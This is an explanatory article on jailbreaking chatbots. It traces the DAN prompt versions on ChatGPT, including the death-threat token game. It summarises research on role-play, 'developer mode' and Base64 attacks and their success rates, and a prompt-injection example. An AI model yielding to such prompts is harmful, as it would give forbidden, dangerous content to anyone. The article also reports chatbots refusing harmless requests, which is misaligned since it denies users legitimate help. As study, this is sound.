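# Jailbreaking commercial chatbots: DAN-style prompts and direct API access

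## What stands between a user and a chatbot's answer

Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude decline some requests. They usually will not explain how to build a bomb or write code to break into a stranger's server. Since December 2022, when ChatGPT was new, users have looked for ways around these limits. Some paste in a prompt that tells the model to play a character with no rules. The best known of these characters is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Other users leave the official app and reach the same model through the API (application programming interface) of its provider, the company that trains and serves the model. The API lets software send text to the model and receive its replies.

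DAN-style prompts and direct API access affect different safeguards, though discussions of chatbot limits often treat them as one practice. Tracing a message from the keyboard to the model is the easiest way to see the difference.

### From message to reply

A person in a chat app sees only their own messages and the replies, but the model also receives a system prompt, which is text that whoever runs the application places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that Claude's website, desktop apps and mobile apps all use one at the start of every conversation. It gives Claude current information about the company's models and products, and encourages certain behavior, such as discussing topics factually. The app adds the user's message after this text and, according to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the model receives both "as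 a single command".

The model breaks this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly computes a likely next token until the reply is complete. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A language model processes both as one stream of tokens, whereas a database can keep a command separate from the text it operates on.

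Providers do label the parts of that stream. In its *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) assigns every message a role: "system" for text that OpenAI adds, "developer" for text from whoever built the application, "user" for the end user's input, and further roles for the model's own replies and the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one from the higher-ranked role, and a developer outranks a user. OpenAI trains its models to follow this order. David C counts such training as one of the attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one. The journalist Eva Wolfangel makes the same point on the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk, explaining that the chatbot receives both the maker's rules and the user's input as text and has to work out each time which matters more.

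(The labels have shifted over the years. In the May 2024 version of the document, OpenAI (2024) noted that the "developer" role had formerly gone by the name "system". "System prompt" in what follows means the application's instructions, whatever label they travel under.)

### Four safeguards and who controls them

Whoever runs the application controls the system prompt, which the application sends along with the conversation. An operator can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model, although people often mistakenly describe it as "hardcoded" into the chatbot. In July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, found that its model was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) traced the fix to a few lines added to the prompt, telling the model to rely on independent analysis. The same month OpenAI launched study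 mode, a tutoring feature for ChatGPT that runs on custom system instructions.

Much of a system prompt has little to do with safety. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites a passage from Claude Opus 4.5's prompt about when to leave out bullet points and bold type. How much safety depends on the prompt seems to vary between providers. Earlier that July, Grok had produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison reports that Ian Bicking, another programmer, doubted that a prompt edit could fully explain the posts, since such an edit cannot push other models that far. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok's training provided less protection than its competitors' did, so its safety depended more on the prompt.

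Before anyone opens the app, the provider trains the model to decline certain requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it affects the model's responses whichever program sends the request. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior it intends for Claude, as part of this training. The document covers the general-access models that Anthropic deploys in its own products and through its API, and it includes a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

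OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the *Model Spec*, and jailbreaks can exploit the gaps. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the mismatch. Training can never cover every situation that comes up in real use, and a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

Classifiers are separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them. The company that serves the model usually runs them on its own servers, so they may still apply when a user switches from the app to the API. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra automated checks in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. A check may delay the reply, and the product may then withhold it. A notice of such a check does not necessarily mean that OpenAI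 has found a violation. These checks do not cover explicit stories or insults, so blocking those depends more on the model's own training.

Account enforcement acts on the person or organization behind the requests, and it takes days rather than the seconds a classifier takes. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this process for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its successors. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model.

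Enforcement also addresses some misuse that refusal training cannot prevent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* uses shoplifting as an example. The model should not list effective methods for a would-be thief, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, and the two answers overlap. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper, OpenAI considers this misuse by a human rather than misbehavior by the model, and names action against the user's account as the remedy.

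Which model a customer can use may depend on their account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities but is open only to organizations that have passed one of Anthropic's verification programs.

### One request, four routes

Someone who wants code to break into a company's server could ask a chatbot for it in several ways. They could use the provider's official app. They could use a chat program of their choice with an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer to the provider. A chat program that reaches the model through the API is an independent frontend if someone other than the provider made it. They could also use a relay, a service that passes requests to a provider through accounts or keys that do not belong to the users. Or they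 could run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, on their own computer.

| Route | System prompt | Refusal training | Classifiers | Account enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official app | Remains, in the provider's wording | Remains | Remain | Remains, against the user's account |
| User's own API key | App's text absent; the user or the frontend supplies one or none, and the provider may add its own | Remains | Remain where the provider applies them to the API | Remains, against the user as holder of the key |
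| Relay | App's text absent if the relay uses an API key; the relay may add its own | Remains, if the relay really forwards to the model it advertises | Remain where the provider applies them | Falls on the owner of the account or key |
| Open-weight model on the user's computer | Absent unless the user writes one | Remains in the published weights, though further training can weaken it | Absent unless the user installs one | Absent |

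A request made with the user's own API key may still include a hidden system prompt. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, with no system prompt of his own, and got the correct answer, which the model could only have had from text that someone else supplied. When he added an instruction to speak French, he got the same date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. The *Model Spec* allows OpenAI to insert system messages into API calls, and developers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. Using the API therefore avoids the app's system prompt, but not necessarily every system prompt.

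When people use a chatbot through a relay, the provider can penalize the wrong person. OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* explains that the code lets a developer trace abuse to one individual and makes it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt access for everyone else. OpenAI can refuse all future GPT-5 requests from a single identifier, although its *Safety checks* warns that the block works only if the developer stops that person from opening a new account. If requests carry no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the entire organization's access when suspicious traffic exceeds its thresholds, according to its developer guidance on cybersecurity safeguards. That rule applies to customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which OpenAI does not store their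 traffic. The provider sees all the users of a relay that sends no identifiers as one customer, so the penalty falls on the owner of the key.

The person running an open-weight model decides which safeguards to install. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, has them send each request first to gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier model from OpenAI, together with a written policy. The sample policy forbids requests for credentials or secret keys. The university's developers have to write the policy and add the call themselves, while a private user at home can skip both steps.

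### Ordinary API use

Calling the API without the app's system prompt is not by itself a jailbreak, because providers sell API access for use this way. Anthropic states that its updates to the apps' system prompt do not apply to the API. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Different output generated for same prompt in chat mode and API mode* explains that ChatGPT brings its own system prompt and passes recent messages back to the model, while an API customer has to write the prompt and build the memory. The *Model Spec* expects some customers to be both developer and end user, and notes that the model cannot tell whether a separate end user exists.

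Replies from OpenAI's own chatbot and from an API frontend can differ for reasons unrelated to evading rules. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no developer or user can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the model should generally oblige a user who asks for a roast, even though a default discourages abuse. Some of OpenAI's public commitments also bind only its own consumer products, though it encourages API developers to follow them. A blunter answer through an independent frontend may therefore result from a permitted change to a default. The hard rules and usage policies still apply. Pasting a DAN-style prompt into an API frontend changes both the prompt and the means of access, so the result cannot show which change produced the answer.

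### Jailbreak, prompt injection and attack success rate

"Jailbreaking" comes from consumer electronics, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions, most famously from Apple devices to run software from outside Apple's store. A chatbot jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its training or its provider's rules would have it refuse.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the names are often confused. Willison (2024), whose post is titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", distinguishes them by target, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. The most relevant form here hides instructions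 in content from a third party. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains invisible text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter has broken no rule and wants an honest score, whereas in a jailbreak the person typing wants the forbidden answer. Both attacks exploit the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, but a defense that protects the recruiter from instructions hidden in an application does not necessarily stop the recruiter from misusing the model.

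Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model gives the forbidden answer, as judged by a stated rule. If a tester makes 200 attempts and the judge counts 30 forbidden answers, the ASR is 15%. The figure needs a baseline. If the model already answers 24 of the same 200 requests when asked plainly, the jailbreak has added 3 percentage points. The ASR also applies only to the route tested. A test over the API with no system prompt measures refusal training and any classifiers on the API, so its result may not hold in the official app.

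Whether a jailbreak counts as successful can depend entirely on the judge's rule, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. By the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called it at most a narrow, non-universal jailbreak; a universal one is a single method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and, she said, without pay. The model had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the testers asked it to fix the code, and further manual steps turned the results into scripts for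 testing the repairs. She judged that the model had worked as intended, because defenders need it to repair flaws. The letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, so the government's side is known mainly through Anthropic and people Anthropic consulted. The test would be a success for the attacker under a rule that counts any help obtained after a refusal, but might not be under a rule that counts only final answers that are themselves forbidden.

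## The DAN prompt on ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users had found several ways past its refusals by the end of the day, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that collected their attempts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry titled *Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease* that gives the same date and links to eleven reports.

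Some of these methods stopped working within the week. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* reviews the methods in circulation when ChatGPT was almost a week old. One told the chatbot to switch to an unsafe mode. It had worked on December 4, but a few days later ChatGPT replied that it could not enter any mode except its default one. The review calls this a partial fix, because a variation still worked.

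That December, the blog Astral Codex Ten described how OpenAI was probably making such repairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people put problematic questions to the model, and training then makes the answers they prefer more likely and the ones they dislike less likely. The model generalizes from the examples to some extent, so training against one bigoted sentence also discourages similar ones. Progress can be slow, though. When Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, trained a story-writing model to avoid violence, it needed about six thousand examples of failure to halve the failure rate. The blog suggested that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly so that users would find the failures for free.

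### Who wrote the first DAN prompt

DAN appeared in mid-December 2022 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for users of the chatbot. Sources disagree about who wrote it. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits a user called u/Seabout, who posted instructions on December 15. Most journalists credit u/walkerspider, a college student who gave his name only as Walker. He told Getahun (2023), who interviewed him for *Breaking ChatGPT* in Insider (now Business Insider), that the prompt had taken him about an hour and a half of testing. He also spoke to The Washington Post for *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), which gives his post's title as "DAN is my new friend".

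u/walkerspider has a better claim than u/Seabout to having created DAN. What appears to be u/Seabout's post is titled "The Human version of DAN", according to Know Your Meme, which makes sense only if another DAN was already in circulation. The games site Kotaku also credits u/walkerspider, and describes an exchange in which he asked DAN for the date. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* quotes DAN's reply from Kotaku as December 14, 2022, the day before u/Seabout's post.

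The app had probably supplied that date in hidden text, as OpenAI's API did when Willison asked GPT-5 for the date in 2025. Kotaku treats the date as an invention, since ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021 and could not search the web, but a model would be unlikely to come so close to the right date by chance. Some doubt remains because the press accounts place Walker's post in December without giving a day.

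### What the prompt contained

The prompt told the model to play DAN, a character who was exempt from the rules set for AI systems and should never call a task impossible. It also included a short reminder for the user to send whenever the model broke character. The early version asked for two answers to each question, one from ordinary ChatGPT and one from DAN, so a refusal and an answer could appear side by side.

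Users typed the DAN prompt into the official app, so it removed none of the safeguards there. It worked when the model gave more weight to the user's instructions than to its training to refuse.

### From DAN 2.0 to the token game

Within days, some users found that Walker's prompt no longer worked reliably. ChatGPT would take on the role but still refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19. Others on the forum rewrote the prompt and numbered their versions. According to Know Your Meme, u/AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on December 16. u/sinwarrior wrote version 2.5 after users noticed that words in the prompt such as "inappropriate" made ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0, by David Blunk, came out on January 9, 2023. Walker told The Washington Post that at one point it was no longer enough to ask ChatGPT to "pretend".

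On February 4, u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a game with a penalty. DAN started with 35 tokens and lost four each time it refused a request on ethical grounds. These tokens were points in the game, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. The ninth refusal would use them up, and DAN would then, according to the prompt, cease to exist. Users could not carry out this threat because they cannot shut ChatGPT down. The count existed only as text in the conversation, with no program keeping score.

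Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that models like ChatGPT do not think, but only predict the next word. In stories and conversations, people who receive a death threat often become afraid and give in. The Post's interpretation was that ChatGPT responded to the prompt's empty threat with a plausible continuation of the same kind.

DAN 5.0 made the prompt famous outside Reddit. A tweet about it by Justine Moore drew almost 7,300 likes in a day, and within two weeks Insider, the Post, Kotaku, CNBC and Vice had covered DAN. Kotaku mistook the version numbers, which tracked users' rewrites of the prompt, for a count of DAN's deaths in the game.

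DAN 6.0 and SAM, or "simple DAN", followed on February 7. SAM was only a few lines long, according to Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT*. Other users gave the character new names, such as PACO. SAM's success suggests that neither the token game nor the length of the earlier prompts was essential, though nobody compared the versions under controlled conditions at the time.

### What came out

The screenshots that spread on Reddit and Twitter came from people who had got the prompt to work. Reporters who tried it had mixed results. CNBC got a violent haiku and other material that ChatGPT would normally withhold, but Dirks (2023), in *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT*, adds that the tool apparently worked only sporadically. Vice's technology desk, Motherboard, got ChatGPT to play DAN, then asked for the worst word it knew and for a government secret. ChatGPT declined both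 requests "even as DAN".

Brandon Gorrell of the publication Pirate Wires also got the chatbot to accept the role and act frightened, but it would not help him steal candy from a gas station. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell estimates that for every Reddit comment saying the prompt worked, two said it did not. This is one reader's impression, and people whose attempts failed may have been more or less likely to comment. Still, it suggests that failure was common even in the week DAN 5.0 was new.

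Much of what DAN produced was trivial or made up. It swore while adding one and one. It said the CIA killed President Kennedy and predicted that AI would escape human control on December 21, 2045, at 11:11 a.m. One user who asked how to breathe was told that breathing was unethical, and SAM told another that the world's leaders were lizards from another dimension. The prompts encouraged such answers by instructing the model to present unverified information and never to admit that it could not do something. A model following those instructions will invent an answer when it has none. The press reports give examples but no counts, so their coverage doesn't establish what share of DAN's answers were like this.

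u/SessionGloomy later wrote a version called DAN Heavy, which could play a Russian hacker and write what looked like malware. Pero reports in the Inverse magazine article *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building* that the code was nonsense.

Other answers were nastier or potentially more useful to a criminal. DAN explained in what order to pull out a person's teeth to cause the most pain, and listed words common in racist and homophobic arguments online. Pero writes that he watched ChatGPT describe step by step how to build explosives. He does not say whether anyone checked the steps, and ChatGPT readily made things up while sounding confident. Pero also cites the security firm Check Point, which found would-be criminals using a fairly simple script to get around OpenAI's moderation and produce phishing scams and malware.

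### What the users wanted

Few of the people who wrote these prompts said they wanted dangerous information. Walker had seen others on the forum making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one. He told Getahun that the restrictions were also blocking content that probably should have been allowed. Blunk, the author of DAN 3.0, supported OpenAI's wish to be responsible for its model but thought it had become "too restrictive". He also enjoyed breaking things, as people who work in computer security often do. u/SessionGloomy said he wanted to see whether he could beat the filters and whether his post would be more popular than other DAN authors' posts. He later told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship".

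Some of the complaints concerned harmless requests. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), a Bloomberg article that Fortune carried, describes two cases. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. It would not, so he used a jailbreak prompt and eventually got a forecast, which was wrong. Another user could get ChatGPT to imitate Ernest Hemingway without a jailbreak, but found the jailbroken prose closer to Hemingway’s own.

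Politics was another motive. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose "sociopolitical biases" built into ChatGPT. Gorrell mentions the complaint that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not Donald Trump, and notes that other users did get admiring poems about Trump. Vice rejected the charge of bias, arguing that these users were objecting to moderation that kept the model from spreading hate speech and conspiracy theories it would otherwise have picked up from its training text. That argument fits the requests for slurs that Vice describes, but not Riedl's basketball forecast, where the refusal protected no one in any obvious way.

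OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly accepted the users' complaint. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the company wanted users to have a lot of control within very broad bounds but had not yet worked out how to give it to them. He expected jailbreaking to decline as OpenAI solved that problem.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI declined to comment on DAN when the Post and Vice asked, and it rarely explains how it fixes a particular loophole, so outsiders know about its early patches mainly from users whose prompts stopped working. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. Vice reported in February that OpenAI kept disabling new versions of DAN and appeared to have added more filters. By February 6, people on the forum were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT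 to stop responding to the name "DAN" itself.

Users could have mistaken chance failures for a patch. ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that works one time in three will seem to some users to have stopped working overnight. But chance alone does not easily explain why several versions failed in turn and users had to find different wording each time. OpenAI was also openly updating the model throughout this period, and it probably did train against DAN, although outsiders could not tell which change disabled which version.

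OpenAI was more forthcoming in April 2023, when a spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models and learns from how they use them. OpenAI may warn, suspend or ban people who repeatedly send prompts that violate its policies, such as requests to generate malware or hateful content.

Metz's article centers on Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. In early 2023 he set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty program to pay people for finding weaknesses. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he added. Red teaming means attacking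 a system to find its faults.

By then, prompts that worked on one model were already failing on the next. One prompt on Albert's site told the chatbot to act as an evil confidant. It could get the original ChatGPT model to explain how to pick a lock, but it seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March with stronger restrictions. Users kept copying many such prompts from site to site, but a prompt's popularity was poor evidence that it still worked.

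### Why role-play weakened refusals

In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt published the most influential explanation, *Jailbroken*, which proposed that safety training fails for two reasons they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a provider trains a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually fit together, but a user can write a prompt in which refusing would mean ignoring harmless-looking instructions or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The model then sometimes answers the harmful request. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds. The formula includes a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the original model, and another term that keeps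 it good at predicting ordinary text. Both terms push the model to keep some of its original behavior, even during safety training.

Astral Codex Ten had described a related conflict in ChatGPT's ordinary answers in December 2022. It supposed that human raters wanted ChatGPT to be helpful, truthful and inoffensive, and gave examples in which the chatbot sacrificed truth to be helpful or inoffensive.

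Wei and colleagues use DAN as an example of competing objectives. The prompt gives many instructions for playing the character, which exploits the model's training to follow instructions. It also asks the model to begin its answers with the character's name. Because each new token depends on those before it, this opening makes an answer in DAN's voice more likely to follow than ChatGPT's standard apology.

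The second hypothesis, mismatched generalization, is that a model can understand some kinds of request that its safety training never covered. The model learns its general abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, while safety training uses a smaller and narrower set of examples. Wei and colleagues demonstrate this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but had probably seen few if any examples of refusing a request written in it.

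DAN prompts are in plain English, so they fit the first hypothesis more obviously than the second. The second may still apply if the safety examples of late 2022 included few harmful requests inside long role-play instructions, but only OpenAI knows what those examples were.

### What Wei and colleagues tested

The main experiment used 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and half were adapted from requests Anthropic had used in red teaming. The tests were demanding because the companies had used such examples to inform their safety training. The team sent each request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in 30 forms, including a direct request as a control, and labeled the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success for the attacker if it addressed the forbidden request, whether or not it was correct.

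The 30 did not include DAN itself, but they did include four prompts from Jailbreak Chat that the team describes as similar in spirit to DAN. The team picked the two with the most votes and the two with the highest scores under the site's own rating on April 13, 2023. The table gives the success rates of three of them, with the plain request and the encoded request for comparison.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
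|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play prompt "AIM" | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode", version 2 | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Encoded in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Role-play made OpenAI's models much more likely to answer forbidden requests. GPT-4 answered one of 32 when asked plainly and 24 when the AIM prompt came first, a gain of about 72 percentage points. The team then tried AIM on 317 further requests that it had not looked at while designing its attacks. GPT-4 had generated these requests, and neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer them when asked directly. AIM succeeded on 86% of them with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, so the result did not depend on the original 32.

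Claude's near-immunity to role-play attacks seems to have come from training aimed at them. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had taught the model to refuse harmful role-play. (They report in their text that all such attacks on Claude had a 0% success rate, although their detailed results show one at 9%.) The training also led Claude to refuse a harmless control request when it came inside one of these prompts. Claude had apparently learned to reject the form of the prompt along with the harm, much as DAN's writers had complained about ChatGPT. The training did not protect Claude against other methods, and it answered each of the 32 requests under at least one of the attacks.

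Two smaller comparisons test the first hypothesis more directly. In one, the team asked GPT-4 to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, and 22% of attempts succeeded, compared with 6% when the opening was a simple greeting. In the other, rules against the usual language of refusal succeeded 25% of the time, while the reversed rules never succeeded. Both results support the idea that the particular instructions matter, not just the presence of extra text around the request.

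The Base64 results support the second hypothesis. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode the requests, so it gave few harmful answers. GPT-4 decoded them and answered about a third. The more capable model was therefore more vulnerable to this attack, even though it resisted role-play better. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. They also argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they guard, because a filter that cannot decode a message will not detect harmful content in it.

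These figures do not measure how often the same prompts worked in the ChatGPT app. The team tested OpenAI's models with OpenAI's suggested one-sentence system prompt, instructing the model to be a helpful assistant, instead of the app's own system prompt. They also set the models to choose the most likely token at every step, which makes results easier to repeat but hides the variation users saw when a prompt worked on one try and failed on the next. The strongest attacks remained effective when the team allowed more randomness.

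### Later evidence from inside the models

Wei and colleagues could only observe the inputs and outputs of commercial models, which they acknowledge gave them indirect confirmation at best. Researchers with open-weight models can also examine internal representations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt.

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) studied three of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma-7b. They first gave each model 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests of similar format and length. For each request, they recorded the model's representation at the last token, a long list of numbers, and reduced it to a point on a plane. In the Llama models, the harmless and harmful requests formed separate clusters, so the models evidently distinguished between them.

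The researchers then added jailbreak prompts to the same plane. These came from three automated methods and did not include a hand-written DAN prompt. Successful jailbreaks lay closer to the harmless cluster than failed ones. In the smaller Llama 2 model, the original harmful requests lay on average 85 units from the center of the harmless cluster, measured along the line between the two centers. With one of the methods, failed jailbreaks were about 75 units away and successful ones about 46. When the team pushed prompts further in the harmless direction, one attack's success rate on the larger Llama 2 model rose from 26% to 62%. This makes it less likely that a prompt's position on the plane is only a side effect of success.

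Gemma-7b fit the pattern less well. Its two clusters overlapped heavily, and with one method the successful jailbreaks lay slightly farther from the harmless center than the failed ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of explicit safety training. If they are right, that training partly creates the separation that jailbreaks exploit.

These findings don't clearly favor mismatched generalization over competing objectives. The shift toward the harmless cluster seems to fit mismatched generalization, in which a jailbreak looks harmless to the model and so gets around training that depends on recognizing harm, better than competing objectives, in which the model still registers the harm but complies anyway. But the last token comes just before the reply, so its representation may already reflect whether the model is about to answer or refuse. In that case, either cause could produce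 the shift. The successful prompts also did not fall fully within the harmless cluster. In the smaller Llama 2 model, prompts from two of the three methods ended up about halfway between the two clusters, and those from the third came closer to the harmless one.

More recent work has kept both hypotheses without settling how much each explains. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent account, but says that researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. It proposes refining the account by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims experimental support for mismatched generalization because techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination. The strongest attacks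 that Wei and colleagues found in 2023 were also combinations. These results fit mismatched generalization but do not rule out the other hypothesis, since adding techniques can also add pressure to comply.

### What remains unexplained

Neither hypothesis predicts which role-play prompt will work. The evil-confidant prompt came from the same website as AIM and also gave the model a wicked character to play. On GPT-4, it succeeded with none of the 32 requests, while AIM succeeded with 24. Wei and colleagues offer no way to measure how strongly a prompt makes the model's objectives conflict before testing it, so one could say that AIM created a stronger conflict only after seeing the results.

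The prompt's placement also mattered. When the team moved the evil-confidant prompt from the user's message to the system prompt, its success rate on GPT-4 rose from zero to 53%. The character alone was therefore not enough to overcome GPT-4's refusals. A model trained to give more weight to the system prompt might well behave this way, and the result fits the competing objectives explanation.

The character's contribution to DAN is even harder to determine. A chatbot's usual polite, apologetic manner is itself a role that it learned in training. Refusals may be part of that role, so a model that takes on a different one may stop refusing. The people who wrote the DAN prompt seem to have thought so, and Walker described his aim as telling ChatGPT to "be your real self". But reporters at Motherboard and Pirate Wires got ChatGPT to speak as DAN and still met refusals, so taking on the character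 did not by itself remove the model's limits.

Wei and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the character either. Their role-play prompts combined a character with detailed instructions and a prescribed opening for the answer, and their smaller comparisons varied only the instructions and the opening. A proper test would run the same requests with and without the character while keeping the other parts fixed. The death threat in DAN 5.0 needs the same kind of test. Users credited it with frightening the chatbot into obedience, but DAN 5.0 also differed from earlier versions in other ways, and SAM, which appeared three days later, was only a few lines long.

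## JailbreakHub and the survival of prompts online

Wei and colleagues took their role-play prompts from one website, Jailbreak Chat, and tested only four. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and classified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They called their system for collecting, sorting and testing these prompts JailbreakHub. Because they followed the prompts from site to site and tested them on several models, their results help to distinguish how long a prompt stays online from how long it works.

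### Where the prompts came from

The team drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. FlowGPT, a website where users post prompts under tags they choose, supplied 405 jailbreaks, more than any other source. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak supplied 225, and Jailbreak Chat, which stopped updating after May 2023, supplied 79.

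The team mostly relied on the platforms' users to identify jailbreaks, accepting prompts that carried a tag such as "Jailbreak" and all prompts from sources devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people independently labeled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

The total is the sum of the counts for the 14 sources, so a prompt that someone copied from Reddit to a website probably appears twice. The total also omits jailbreaks that nobody tagged or that people shared privately.

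### Sorting the prompts into families

People who repost a jailbreak often change a name or add a paragraph. To find these variants, the team measured the Levenshtein distance between every pair of prompts, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The team then converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. The 1,405 prompts form almost a million pairs, of which 0.457%, or about 4,500, passed this threshold.

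The Louvain algorithm, a standard method, then searched the network for groups with many links inside them and few to the outside, and found 131. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the number does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. A stricter threshold would have cut more links and probably produced more groups. The count of 131 is also not a count of jailbreak methods, because the comparison covers only wording and two prompts that use the same trick in different words will land in different groups.

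Shen and colleagues call these groups of similar texts "communities", a term from network analysis. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites the finding as 131 jailbreak communities across platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which a reader could easily take to mean 131 groups of people.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. The team concentrated on the 11 largest and named each one. "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants, which average 426 tokens. "Advanced" prompts combine several tactics and average 934 tokens. Other families set the conversation in a fictional world or ask for two characters with opposing views.

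Across the whole collection, jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. They were longest in June, September and November 2023, months when OpenAI released updates. The extra length may not have helped. Among the 55 prompts that the team tested most thoroughly, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and chance could easily explain that correlation.

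### Who shared them, and where they went

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. The team concludes that most contributors were amateurs, whose prompts were not guaranteed to work. Commenters often debated whether the prompts worked, as Gorrell noticed when DAN 5.0 was new.

A small group of 28 accounts kept revising and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, a Discord user, posted 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023. That user soon moved on from targeting GPT-3.5 to targeting GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard.

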